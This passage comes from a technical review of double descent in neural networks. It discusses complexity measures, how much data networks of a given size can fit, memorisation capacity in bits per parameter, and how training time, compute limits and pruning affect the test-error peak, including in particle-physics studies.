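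Almeida's fresh starts on clean digits gave no peak, which conflicts with the control. The two remaining changes could explain the difference, though nobody has tested this. Or the peak on clean digits may be so small that it depends on details such as batch size. Either way, the original digit curve is poor evidence about the effect of size alone.

Allerbo and Schön provide better evidence. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs, using 1,000 tiny greyscale images from CIFAR-10. Belkin and colleagues had reused weights on the same task, but Allerbo and Schön started every network from random weights chosen in the same way. Test error still showed double descent as the number of hidden units grew.

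Cheng and Spiegel's convolutional networks are a stronger test because they are larger and were trained the same way at every width. Each network started from random weights and trained for 200,000 steps with the same schedule of step sizes, on the same images and corrupted labels. The networks had a peak with both noisy and random labels, and a switch in method cannot explain it because the method did not change at the threshold.

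A tree can't grow any further once its leaves are pure, so an experimenter who wants more parameters must start adding trees, whereas a network can always be made wider. Averaging separately trained networks also lowers the peak, much as adding trees does, but in these experiments widening a single network was enough to bring the error down again.

### Feature-similarity complexity

Allerbo and Schön propose their own measure to replace both the parameter count and the effective number. It compares the features that a model uses for different inputs. If two inputs have almost identical features, the model has to treat them alike. If their features have little in common, it can change its prediction for one without affecting the other. The feature-similarity complexity is

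FC = 1 − E[cos² θ(*x*, *x*′)],

where θ is the angle between the feature vectors of two randomly chosen inputs and E is the average over such pairs. It is 0 when all the vectors point along the same line and 1 when they are all at right angles. For *k* nearest neighbours it equals 1 − (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1). With *p* independent standard normal features it is 1 − 1/*p*, so ten features give 0.9 and a hundred give 0.99.

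This measure depends on what the features allow, not on how training uses them. Adding a ridge penalty to a regression lowers the effective number of parameters, because predictions then depend less on individual labels, but it leaves the feature-similarity complexity unchanged. Allerbo and Schön call measures like the effective number of parameters "function complexity" and measures like feature-similarity complexity "model complexity".

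With random Fourier features, Allerbo and Schön's new measure rose with the number of features, and the second descent remained. It had to, because a measure that always rises with size can stretch or squeeze the horizontal axis but can't change the order of the points on it. The effective number removes double descent largely because it does change that order.

The second descent also persisted in random forests, where averaging the trees raises FC but lowers the effective number. Both measures depend on an average of squares. In a single tree, two examples have a similarity of 1 if they share a leaf and 0 if they don't. If they share a leaf in only one of two trees, their average similarity is 0.5 and its square is 0.25, whereas the average of the two squares is 0.5. Averaging the trees therefore lowers the squared similarity. FC is one minus that quantity, so complexity rises. The effective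 number is an average of squared weights that isn't subtracted from 1, so it falls.

Neither result shows whether a forest is more complex than a tree. A forest can make finer distinctions between inputs than a single tree, and its predictions depend less on any one label. The two measures describe different properties, and the weaker dependence on individual labels explains why the error falls.

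Allerbo and Schön take a network's feature vector to be the list of rates at which its output changes with each parameter. They calculate the complexity repeatedly during training because the features change, then average the results, giving more weight to periods when the training loss fell quickly.

On this measure, the second descent disappeared in both of their network experiments. On the digits, the larger networks with random starts scored as less complex than the smaller ones that had reused weights. On the cats and dogs, complexity eventually fell as the networks got wider, although every network had started in the same way. With boosting on the same pictures, test error showed double descent as the trees got deeper, but not when plotted against the new measure. This is another boosting peak along a single axis. Allerbo and Schön suggest that models with more capacity can adapt to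 the data more easily and so don't have to become as complex.

This idea fits the view that larger networks find simpler solutions, but the evidence is still thin. It comes from tiny images and 1,000 training examples, and for the networks, Allerbo and Schön calculated the complexity from only 20 of those examples at a time.

The weighting may also hide what happens near the threshold. If the complexity is 0.5 while the loss falls from 1 to 0.1, and 0.9 while it falls from 0.1 to zero, the weighted average is 0.54, close to the early value. Networks often fit wrong labels late in training, when little loss remains, so the period that contributes most to the peak might barely affect the average.

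Nakkiran and colleagues' effective model complexity avoids this choice of weights because it counts the examples a training procedure can fit. Allerbo and Schön find that idea intuitive but say the number is often impossible to calculate in practice, especially for over-parameterised models.

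## How much training data can a network of a given size fit?

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues estimated effective model complexity (EMC) by brute force, training many kinds of network over and over on larger and larger samples.

### The measurement

For each network, the procedure works like this:

1. Train the network from random weights on a small random sample of the data.
2. If it classifies every training example correctly, start again with new random weights and a new, larger sample.
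3. If it gets any example wrong, train it three more times with different seeds.
4. If those runs fail too, take the largest sample that the network fitted perfectly as its EMC.

This standard is stricter than that of Nakkiran and colleagues, who allowed one error in ten. Relaxing it to 98% accuracy made little difference. The retries push the estimate up slightly. If a network fits a given sample in half of all runs, it will fail four times in a row only about 6% of the time, so the search will usually move on to a larger sample.

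A network can also fail because its training stopped too early. To rule this out, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues required every run to pass three checks:

- The gradient, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights, had to be close to zero. They set the cut-off by hand for each type of network, using runs on small samples that had clearly converged.
- The average loss had to go ten epochs without falling.
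- The matrix describing the curvature of the loss could have no eigenvalue below −0.01. A clearly negative eigenvalue means that the loss still curves downwards in some direction, so the run has stopped at a saddle point and not at a minimum.

These checks show only that ordinary training converged without fitting the data perfectly. A better solution may still exist, but EMC is supposed to measure what ordinary training can fit.

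Most standard datasets are too small to show how much data a large network can fit, so the main experiments used 20 million artificial photographs in ten classes, made by an image generator. The researchers trained the networks without weight decay or data augmentation, and tuned the learning rate and batch size for each set-up.

### Real labels and random labels

With random labels, networks fitted far fewer images than they had parameters, though the number fitted grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count, as it does in linear regression. With correct labels, CNNs fitted more images than they had parameters, but fully connected networks still fitted fewer.

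These findings are compatible because a network doesn't have to memorise images it would classify correctly anyway. Suppose a network with 20,000 parameters can memorise 10,000 images. If the labels are random and there are ten classes, it classifies a tenth of the images correctly by chance and has to memorise the rest, so it can fit about 11,000 images, or 0.56 per parameter. If the labels are correct and it classifies 70% of new images correctly, it has to memorise only 30% and can fit about 33,000, or 1.7 per parameter. This calculation is rough because memorising one image can disturb the predictions for others.

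CNNs generalise better, but they also fitted more *randomly* labelled images per parameter than fully connected networks or vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conclude that the CNN architecture itself uses parameters more efficiently.

The number of images a network can fit also depends on the images themselves. When the researchers rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way, CNNs fitted fewer images, while fully connected networks, whose design doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours, fitted as many as before. Pure noise was easier to fit than randomly labelled photographs, perhaps because noisy images lie far apart and are easy to separate.

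Merging the classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, larger ones made correct labels easier to fit and random labels harder to fit. One explanation is that with only a few classes, random labels force the network to put many dissimilar images in the same class.

The choice of optimiser also affected how much data a network could fit. With correct labels, SGD fitted more than full-batch descent, which uses every example in each step, and about as much as Shampoo, a more elaborate optimiser. We might have expected SGD to fit less than full-batch descent, because many researchers think the randomness of its small batches discourages overfitting. SGD's advantage disappeared with random labels, so it seems to help a network find patterns that cover many images rather than increase how much it can memorise.

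### Why the gap predicts generalisation

A network that only stored its training examples would fit as many random labels as correct ones. If it fits many more correct labels, it must be using patterns that the images share, and those patterns should also help it label new images.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues calculated the percentage by which a network's EMC was higher with correct labels than with random ones. Networks with a larger increase tended to have a smaller generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training and test data. The correlation was −0.93 for CNNs and −0.87 for fully connected networks.

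The amount of data a network can fit doesn't show how much of it the network memorised. Two networks might each fit 30,000 correctly labelled images, one by memorising nearly all of them and the other by memorising 10,000 and getting the rest right from general patterns. Only a test with random labels would tell them apart. Capacity and generalisation can also change separately. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for flat solutions, improved generalisation without changing the effective model complexity (EMC).

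The correlations are strong, but they don't establish a cause, because both quantities may change with the size of the network. The measurement is also impractical for predicting test error, because it takes two full searches for the EMC, whereas held-out images give the test error directly.

### Two networks of the same size

Suppose a fully connected network and a CNN each have 100,000 parameters. The fully connected network fits 0.2 examples per parameter and the CNN fits 0.5, so their EMCs are 20,000 and 50,000. The table compares these EMCs with training sets of increasing size.

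| Training examples | Fully connected network | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Past the threshold | Past the threshold |
| 20,000 | At the threshold | Past the threshold |
| 30,000 | Cannot fit them all | Past the threshold |
| 50,000 | Cannot fit them all | At the threshold |
| 100,000 | Cannot fit them all | Cannot fit them all |

Under the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues, if the labels are noisy enough to produce a peak, test error should peak near 20,000 training examples for the fully connected network and near 50,000 for the CNN. With 50,000 examples, the CNN could have higher test error than the fully connected network, even though the CNN uses its parameters more efficiently.

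The peaks would also be at different parameter counts if we fixed the data and changed the size of the networks. If the number of examples fitted per parameter stays constant, the fully connected network needs 250,000 parameters to fit 50,000 examples, and the CNN needs 100,000. Plotting test error against the EMC divided by the number of examples should line up both peaks at a value of one. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did not test this because they were studying what affects capacity, not the peak.

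### More width from the same number of weights

Widening a network normally adds parameters, so it is hard to tell whether the width or the extra parameters improve the results. Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, widened a network but kept the number of weights fixed by deleting randomly chosen connections before training. The table gives their results for ResNet18 on ImageNet.

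| Width | Weights in the dense network | Dense test accuracy | Test accuracy with 11.7 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.7 million | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 90 | 22.8 million | 69.1% | 69.6% |
| 128 | 45.7 million | 70.2% | 70.0% |
| 181 | 90.7 million | 70.9% | 70.7% |
| 256 | 180.6 million | 71.9% | 70.5% |

Widening the network from 64 to 181 improved accuracy by 2.9 percentage points when the number of weights grew almost eightfold, and by 2.6 points when the number stayed constant in a sparse network. At width 256, the sparse network fell behind because it no longer fitted its training data as well.

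The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers. The gains were largest on harder tasks and in smaller networks that could not fully fit their training data, so some of the improvement probably comes from fitting more of that data. But networks that did fit their training data also improved.

In a small test on MNIST, each network had 3,970 weights, enough for a dense network with five hidden units. The best networks were 16 to 32 times as wide and kept only 3–6% of the possible connections. Widening also helped when the network was purely linear, which Golubeva and colleagues take as evidence that extra capacity can't be the whole explanation. But a linear network with five hidden units reduces every image to five numbers before choosing among ten classes, so widening it does increase what it can represent, at least at first, which weakens their argument.

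The researchers also tried narrowing every other layer so that they could widen the rest without adding weights, but this gave almost no improvement. Networks with the same number of weights can also require different amounts of computation. Unless the hardware can skip the missing connections, the sparse network of width 181 does as much arithmetic as the dense one with 90.7 million weights.

### More depth

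Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that adding layers increased the number of examples fitted per parameter more than adding width did, whether the labels were correct or random. In ResNets, a rule that scales depth and width together gave the largest increase.

Besides helping a network fit more data per parameter, depth seems to lower test error, up to a point. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, trained CNNs on CIFAR-100 over a grid of widths and depths and compared networks with equal parameter counts between 100,000 and 1.6 million. Among those that had nearly fitted the training data, deeper networks had lower test loss than wide, shallow ones, which overfitted.

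In *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020) trained ResNets with up to 100 layers on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10. At widths of 16, 32 and 64, test loss first fell and then rose as they added layers, although every network fitted its training data.

The deeper networks in this comparison also have more parameters, because the width stayed fixed. At width 64, going from 34 layers to 100 adds about 39 million. The result therefore counts against the idea that more parameters always help past the interpolation threshold. It may also count against Nakkiran and colleagues' hypothesis that raising the EMC lowers test error once the EMC is sufficiently large. To call it a counterexample, we would need to know that the extra layers raised the EMC of these networks.

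Nichani and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified case, an infinitely wide linear network. A very shallow version averages over the whole image, and a very deep one treats every pixel separately. At some intermediate depth, the network combines neighbouring pixels at a useful scale. If the best depth is intermediate, that would also reconcile their results with those of Maddox and colleagues.

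### Removing weights after training

Pruning means deleting weights from a trained network, usually so that it takes less compute to run. *Sparse Double Descent* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2022) repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from near the start of training, and retrained the network. After ten rounds, about 11% of the weights remain.

They did this with networks trained on noisy labels. Pruning made little difference at first, but test accuracy then dropped near the point where the network could only just fit its training labels. Accuracy recovered with further pruning because the network could no longer fit so many wrong labels. With still more pruning, it collapsed. This is roughly the model-wise curve read from right to left. The same pattern appeared even when the researchers removed weights at random. More label noise moved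 the drop towards networks with more weights, just as it moves the model-wise peak. *The Quest of Finding the Antidote to Sparse Double Descent* (2023) reports the same pattern for ResNets and vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at every noise level tried.

He and colleagues also put the missing weights back, starting from zero, and continued training with a small learning rate. The networks overfitted badly again. This supports the view that removing the weights had stopped the networks from fitting wrong labels.

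In *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise*, Arora, Irto and colleagues (2023) compared dense and pruned networks by parameter count, with 20% label noise. The table shows some of their results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Weights before pruning | Test error before | Weights in the best pruned network | Test error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,271 | 14.3% | 17,211 | 14.1% |
| 1,689,080 | 18.7% | 19,647 | 13.0% |
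| 10,546,700 | 14.6% | 49,799 | 12.8% |
| 23,725,050 | 13.7% | 57,356 | 12.9% |

The pruned network with 19,647 weights had lower test error than every dense network in the table, including one about 1,200 times as large. It was pruned from the dense network with the highest test error, which was the one closest to the peak. A network with high test error can therefore contain a much smaller one that predicts well.

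On MNIST, the starting networks differed in size by a factor of about 200, but the best pruned networks all had between 4,908 and 17,094 weights. Arora and colleagues call this count the "effective number of parameters" and found that it is higher for harder tasks. Curth and colleagues use the same term for a different quantity.

Pruning did not always help. The largest MNIST network's test error rose from 9.1% before pruning to 9.7% after. The researchers also chose the best pruned network by its test error, which makes that error look slightly lower than it should. Pruning reduces the number of parameters in the final network, but it doesn't save training computation, because it requires training the large network first and then retraining it many times.

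### Bits memorised per parameter

Counting examples is a poor way to compare capacity across tasks, because a random label from a hundred classes contains more information than one from two. A random choice among *V* equally likely options contains log₂ *V* bits, which is 1 bit for two classes and about 6.6 bits for a hundred.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used this unit for transformers. They trained the models on random token sequences, where there is nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. The amount memorised is the information in the dataset minus the bits needed to encode it using the model's predictions. It ranges from zero, for a model that guesses uniformly, to all the information in the dataset, for a model that predicts every token correctly with certainty. A model's capacity is the largest amount it memorises on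 a dataset of any size.

As the dataset grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 64 × 11 = 704 bits, so a transformer with a million parameters could memorise about 5,100 sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision went unused. These figures are lower limits on capacity because training may not find the best solution.

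Morris and colleagues then trained on ordinary web text and compared the information in the dataset with the model's capacity. Test loss rose as the dataset approached that capacity and fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. For a model with one million parameters, at 3.6 bits each, this turning point would be at 3.6 million bits of text. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room to store examples separately has to share information between them, which leads to generalisation.

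This explains why test error peaks as the dataset grows, but not why it falls a second time as the model grows. An over-parameterised model has more than enough capacity to store its examples separately, so a lack of capacity can't explain why it generalises.

### Why the estimates disagree

Other estimates of capacity are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the published range for language models as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, with 2 coming from a study of artificial facts by Allen-Zhu and Li. Three papers from 2026 find values near the bottom of that range or below it:

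- Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest transformer that could learn a set of random facts without a single mistake. For sets of 1,560 facts or more, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.
- Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per parameter in small two-layer transformers with random labels.
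- Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, estimated about 0.5 bits for one-layer transformers and 1 bit for twelve-layer ones, using random sequences of 100 binary digits.

The result for CNNs is similar to the lower figures. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that a CNN with 8-bit parameters could fit one random label for every four parameters. With ten classes, that is about 0.83 bits per parameter.

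Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as memorised. Nguyen and colleagues counted all 100 bits of a sequence as memorised once a model predicted 90% of them correctly. But a model that gets a random tenth of the bits wrong has stored only about 53 bits of information, because correcting its mistakes would take another 47. Their count also leaves out whatever the model has stored about sequences below the 90% mark, which partly offsets the overcount.

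How a network is trained matters at least as much. Basareh and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. In Basareh and colleagues' own experiments, fitting larger sets of facts took much larger transformers when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size than when they tuned more fully.

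Basareh and colleagues report that, with full tuning, the number of facts a transformer can store grows exponentially with its width. But each person or place in their facts had its own row of parameters in a lookup table, and with 49,920 facts that table held 99% of the parameters. Once we count the table, capacity levels off at about 2 bits per parameter, consistent with the usual finding that capacity is proportional to parameter count.

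Two of their other findings seem to conflict with those of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues. They could use smaller transformers with full-batch training than with random batches, and the random batches sometimes caused sudden jumps in the loss. But their facts were random, and SGD had no advantage on random labels in the image experiments either. They also found that, at a fixed width, doubling the number of layers less than doubled the number of facts stored. But the deeper transformers needed most of the 40,000 training steps allowed, so a longer limit might have raised their capacity.

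Song and Ye show that training time depends strongly on spare capacity. Their fitted formula gives about 37 epochs for a transformer to memorise random labels that take up a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 epochs for labels that take up half.

This also affects what a network learns from data that follow a rule. Song and Ye trained transformers on division modulo a prime number, where the answers wrap around like hours on a clock. For the prime 113, the training set has 6,328 examples. Memorising that many random answers would take about 43,000 bits, or roughly 55,000 parameters. Some transformers had more than enough capacity to memorise their training set but learned the rule without memorising the examples first, because at those sizes learning the rule was faster.

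## What happens to the peak when training time or compute is fixed?

Song and Ye's transformers can need thousands of epochs to memorise random labels, and most experimenters stop training long before that. Whether they would still see a peak in test error depends on how they limit training when comparing networks. They can give every network the same number of epochs or the same amount of computation, or compare each network at its best point in training.

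### Three ways to limit training

With equal epochs, every network goes through the training data the same number of times, so wide networks use far more computation than narrow ones.

With equal compute, every network gets the same number of arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per example, at least in networks that use each parameter once per example. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study of networks for high-energy physics (HEP), explains where the six comes from. Making a prediction takes a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, and working out how to change the parameters takes about twice as much again. For *N* parameters, *n* examples and *E* epochs, the total is

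*C* ≈ 6*NnE*.

Suppose we have 50,000 examples and a budget of 3 × 10¹⁵ operations. One epoch takes 6 × 10⁶ × 50,000 = 3 × 10¹¹ operations for a network with a million parameters, so the budget allows 10,000 epochs for this network and fewer for larger ones.

| Parameters | Operations per epoch | Epochs | Steps of 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 × 10¹¹ | 10,000 | 3.9 million |
| 10 million | 3 × 10¹² | 1,000 | 390,000 |
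| 100 million | 3 × 10¹³ | 100 | 39,000 |

The largest network in the table gets less than a tenth of the 500,000 steps that Nakkiran and colleagues gave their convolutional networks. A convolutional network would get even fewer epochs, because it applies each filter at many places in an image.

Early stopping does not give every network the same limit on training time or compute. Some people end the run once validation error, the error on held-out examples, has failed to improve for a set number of epochs. This saves computation, but the run may end before a second descent begins. Others finish a long run and then go back to the best saved version, which does not reduce computation.

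### How a short run moves or hides the peak

A shorter run lowers the effective model complexity (EMC). Suppose a network can fit 50,000 noisy examples after 4,000 epochs but only 30,000 after 100. If the training set has 50,000 examples, the network reaches the interpolation threshold after 4,000 epochs but is still well below it after 100. Training for only 100 epochs therefore moves the peak to a larger network that can fit all 50,000 in that time. If no network in the comparison can do that, no peak appears.

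A short run can also end before the network has learned the wrong labels, which do the most harm. Kubo and colleagues' largest network learned only the correctly labelled images in the first 100 epochs. It fitted most of the wrong labels between then and about epoch 7,000, and its test loss rose as it did so.

A compute limit is harder to reason about because larger networks get fewer epochs but may also need fewer. When random labels fill half a transformer's capacity, Song and Ye's formula implies that a transformer five times as large could memorise them in about 37 epochs instead of 3,100. Each epoch would take five times as much compute, but the whole run would take about 17 times less. A compute limit may therefore favour the larger network near the threshold.

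This can't continue forever, since the number of epochs needed can't fall much below 37 while the compute per epoch keeps rising. At a fixed budget, perhaps only a middle range of sizes would fit the training set, because smaller networks would lack the capacity and larger ones wouldn't get enough epochs. The EMC would then rise and fall with size, and test error could in principle peak twice.

### Why test error can fall twice in one run

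Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the peak during training to the effective model complexity (EMC) passing the number of training examples. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee instead think the peak depends on the order in which a network learns noisy and informative features.

Their model is a linear regression that gradient descent solves step by step. Let *x* measure how strongly a feature varies in the training data and γ be the learning rate. After *t* steps, the share of that feature's signal still to learn is *a* = (1 − γ*x*)ᵗ, so training learns strongly varying features first. If each feature's signal has size 1, its contribution to the test error is

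*a*² + *c*(1 − *a*)².

The first part is signal the model has not yet learned. The second is noise it has already fitted. Here *c* is the error this noise causes once the model has fully learned the feature. Stephenson and Lee put noise only in the strongly varying features.

Suppose a model has two features to learn, a noisy one that it learns quickly and a clean one that it learns slowly. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume it finishes learning the noisy feature before it makes much progress on the clean one.

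| Noise in the quick feature (*c*) | Error at the start | First low point | Peak | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

With little noise, the rise is so small that progress on the slow feature would probably hide it. With moderate noise, there is a clear peak, and it is better to keep training. With heavy noise, the error falls a second time but ends above the first low point, so stopping early is better. The change happens at a *c* of about 1.6.

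The full model behaves in much the same way, and has a peak during training only when the numbers of features and examples are similar. However, this peak depends heavily on the choice of noise. Earlier linear models usually spread the noise evenly over all features and had no such peak.

Stephenson and Lee tested these predictions with ResNet18s of four widths on CIFAR-10, using ten seeds for each combination of width and label noise. With fewer than 2.5% of labels wrong, test error did not peak during training at any width. With 2.5% to 5% wrong, test error at the standard width of 64 peaked but was lowest at the end of training. At width 92, the same happened with 2.5% to 7.5% wrong. With 10% wrong, test error at both widths was lower at the first low point, before the peak, than at the end of training.

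Nakkiran and colleagues saw some runs with 10% noise end below their first low point, so the boundary probably depends on the optimiser and other settings. It may also depend on the kind of mistakes in the labels. Stephenson and Lee left out CIFAR-100 because many of its labels are already doubtful, yet Nakkiran and colleagues found no peak during training when they used those labels unchanged.

Stephenson and Lee also found two ways to remove the peak. In one, they reduced each training image to the 100 patterns that vary most across the dataset, which discards fine detail. The peak disappeared and the network could still fit its training labels, but it predicted less well. In the other, they took networks partway through training and replaced the last layer's weights with an estimate of the values they would eventually reach. This removed the peak at every noise level up to 40%, with test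 error equal to or lower than that of ordinary training.

They call the last-layer result a counterexample to the EMC hypothesis because the network goes from being unable to fit its data to being able to, with no peak in between. But the hypothesis allows a steady fall near the threshold, so the result doesn't contradict it. The result does show that crossing the threshold is not enough to cause a peak.

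Network size matters too, and more training does not seem to make up for a network being too small. In noisy CIFAR-10 experiments by Gamba and colleagues, convolutional networks past the threshold width of 15 had a second descent during training, while narrower ones did not recover within 4,000 epochs. Kubo and colleagues trained for much longer, using three fully connected networks with six, four and two hidden layers, or about 14.4, 9.2 and 3.7 million parameters. The largest began to recover at around epoch 7,000. The other two had not recovered after a million epochs. By then, the middle one had used about 90 times as much computation as the largest had when it began to recover.

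Kubo and colleagues looked for an explanation in the networks' internal activity. As training went on, correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class produced increasingly different activity, especially in the later layers. This could let a network memorise a wrong label without disturbing its other predictions. But the middle network separated the two groups about as well as the largest one did and still failed to recover, so separation can't be the whole explanation.

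### Can longer training replace a larger network?

Boopathy and Fiete claim in *Unified Neural Network Scaling Laws and Scale-time Equivalence* (2024) that enlarging a network has the same effect as training it for proportionally longer. On this view, the result of training a network with *p* parameters for time *t* depends only on the product *pt*, so doubling the parameters and halving the time should give the same result.

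Their argument starts with a very large network in which only a few combinations of parameters affect the output. They treat a smaller network as the same network with its changes restricted to *p* random directions. Each direction contributes, on average, an equal amount to the movement of the combinations that matter, so *p* directions move them *p* times as fast. If α stands for those combinations, *K* for the matrix that extracts them from the full set of parameters, η for the learning rate and *L* for the loss, the average movement is

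*dα*/*dt* = −η*p* *KK*ᵀ∇*L*(α).

Here *p* changes only the speed. Large and small networks follow the same path, but large ones get further along it in the same time.

Any particular set of random directions differs somewhat from the average. Boopathy and Fiete prove that, with high probability, the gap is at most a constant times (*e*^(*kpt*) − 1)/√*p*, where *k* is another constant. If *pt* is held fixed, this bound shrinks as the network grows. But it grows exponentially with training time, so the guarantee is weakest late in training, when a network is most likely to be fitting wrong labels.

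Taken literally, the claim implies that there would be no peak under a fixed compute budget. Computation is also proportional to *pt*, so all three networks in the compute table would end up at the same point, and test error plotted against size would be a flat line.

In their experiments on real networks, however, Boopathy and Fiete measured size as the cube root of the parameter count. By that measure, a network with 100 times the parameters is only 4.6 times as large. With the budgets in the table, the largest network would get less than a twentieth as far along the path as the smallest. Training a small network for longer would always reach a given point with less compute.

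They justify the cube root with a rough argument that it tracks the number of examples a network can fit. This is hard to reconcile with Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' finding that the number of randomly labelled images a network could fit grew roughly in proportion to its number of parameters.

Boopathy and Fiete trained convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. For each width, they recorded how many epochs the network needed before it began to generalise. This number was nearly inversely proportional to the cube root of the parameter count. They also used small networks trained for up to 100 epochs to predict the errors of larger networks trained for a few. The predictions were close, particularly for the size at which networks start to generalise.

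These tests support the equivalence early in training, but they provide little evidence about the peak, which comes later. The relation also did not hold with Adam, where the number of epochs needed first fell and then rose as the networks grew. The three networks of Kubo and colleagues provide a rough test over longer runs. By the cube-root measure, the middle network should have started to recover at about 8,100 epochs and the smallest at about 11,000, but neither did within a million. However, these networks differed in depth and were trained with Adam, so the theory may not apply to them.

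Boopathy and Fiete attribute the model-wise peak to training time. In a fixed number of epochs, a medium-sized network may learn noisy features that are learned quickly but not the slower, informative ones, while a large network can learn both. This could well contribute to the peak in short runs, but it can't explain the peak in random-feature models, where training time plays no part.

They also cite as support that their largest networks sometimes did worse than smaller ones on CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, whereas they say the usual account predicts steady improvement past the threshold. This result doesn't favour their explanation, because test error can also rise again past the threshold in linear regression, as it does when the first few features carry all the signal.

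### The peak in particle-physics data

Particle physicists train networks on simulated collisions, so they know the correct label for every example. The data are still noisy in a sense, because different processes can leave very similar traces in a detector. Many tasks involve jets, narrow sprays of particles.

Vigl and Heinrich (2025), in *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data*, trained small transformers to estimate a jet's momentum. They used 40,000 jets, up to 4,000 epochs and widths from 4 to 2,048. Test loss peaked both as the networks grew and during training, even though the data had not been deliberately corrupted. The second descent did not reach a lower loss than the first in either case.

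Vigl and Heinrich also trained networks to sort collisions into four classes. Test loss descended twice during training on 7 million collisions in their natural proportions, but not on 800,000 collisions spread evenly over the classes. They suspect that unbalanced classes change how quickly a network learns different features, which would fit Stephenson and Lee's account. But the first dataset was almost nine times the size of the second, so class balance may not be the cause.

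With fifteen classes, Vigl and Heinrich compared networks at their best point in training. This removed the peak completely for three-layer networks trained on 3,000 collisions, and loss fell steadily with size. The peak remained for sixteen-layer networks trained on 150,000 collisions, where the largest networks, with up to a billion parameters, clearly beat the small ones. They attribute the difference to the amount of data, but depth changed as well. They also chose the best point using the test data, which makes every network look slightly better than it should.

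In 2026, the ATLAS experiment at CERN published a much larger study. It used up to 7.7 billion simulated jets, almost 25 times as many as the experiment's current working models train on, according to CERN's *ATLAS scales up AI for jet physics and reveals flavour-tagging scaling laws*. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (Vigl, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) cites two results from the ATLAS study. Across a wide range of network sizes, once repeated passes over the data had raised the loss, further training did not bring it back down. The model-wise effect changed the loss by only about one per cent.

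Vigl and colleagues trained networks on between 1,000 and a million jets from a public dataset, repeating the data until the networks stopped improving or overfitted. The size of the smallest network that overfitted grew roughly as the number of jets to the power 0.47, so with a hundred times the data it was only about nine times as large. Networks above that size all reached about the same lowest loss, so the extra parameters used more computation without improving or worsening the result. Reaching a given loss took about ten times as much computation with repeated data as with fresh data.

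*How to scale your HEP ML models*, from October 2026, did find a mild peak. Its networks classified jets from a dataset of about 11 billion. The researchers adjusted the learning rate and batch size to the planned length of each run. The planned length matters for early stopping because the learning rate falls gradually over the whole schedule. If a run planned for 50 passes is stopped after five, the learning rate is still too high, and the network does worse than in a run planned for five.

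They therefore planned runs of many lengths, applied early stopping to each and kept the best result for each network size. A network with 31.5 million parameters did best with five planned passes over 10 million jets, and with 17 planned passes over a billion jets. Even after this selection, loss rose and then fell again as the networks grew. The peak moved to larger networks as the researchers added jets, and flattened out beyond about 100 million jets.

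Vigl and colleagues may have missed such a peak because they used one learning rate and batch size throughout, or because variation between runs can easily hide a rise of about one per cent.

The October study suggests why a peak could survive early stopping. It fits a formula in which repeated passes are worth almost as much as fresh data up to a ceiling, and the ceiling is lower for larger networks. If *N*₀ is about half a million parameters for every million different jets, the ceiling is roughly

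4 × (1 + (*N*₀/*N*)^γ),

where the best-fitting γ is 0.89. For 10 million jets, *N*₀ is 5 million. The ceiling is then about 35 passes for a network with half a million parameters, 8 for one with 5 million and 4.5 for one with 50 million. As networks grow, they at first lose much of the benefit of repetition, which can raise the loss. Once the ceiling levels off near 4, they have little more to lose and the extra parameters lower the loss again. The researchers call this a possible explanation, since they chose the formula to fit their results and did not derive it from a theory.

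The same formula gives the best network and number of passes for any compute budget. At the fitted γ, the lowest achievable loss is almost flat over a roughly tenfold range of budgets before it starts falling again. At larger values of γ, the best choice over some range of budgets is a small network that leaves part of the budget unused, until the budget is large enough to switch to a much larger network.

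*How to scale your HEP ML models* presents this jump as something the formula allows, and the fitted value of γ is too low to produce it. But the data don't determine γ very precisely, since the typical error of the fit rises only from 0.35% at the best value to 0.40% at 1.2.

None of this arises when networks see each jet only once. They have little opportunity to memorise examples they never see again. Here, both 2026 studies fit the loss well with a formula in which the loss can only fall as the network or the dataset grows.

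### Does the peak matter in practice?

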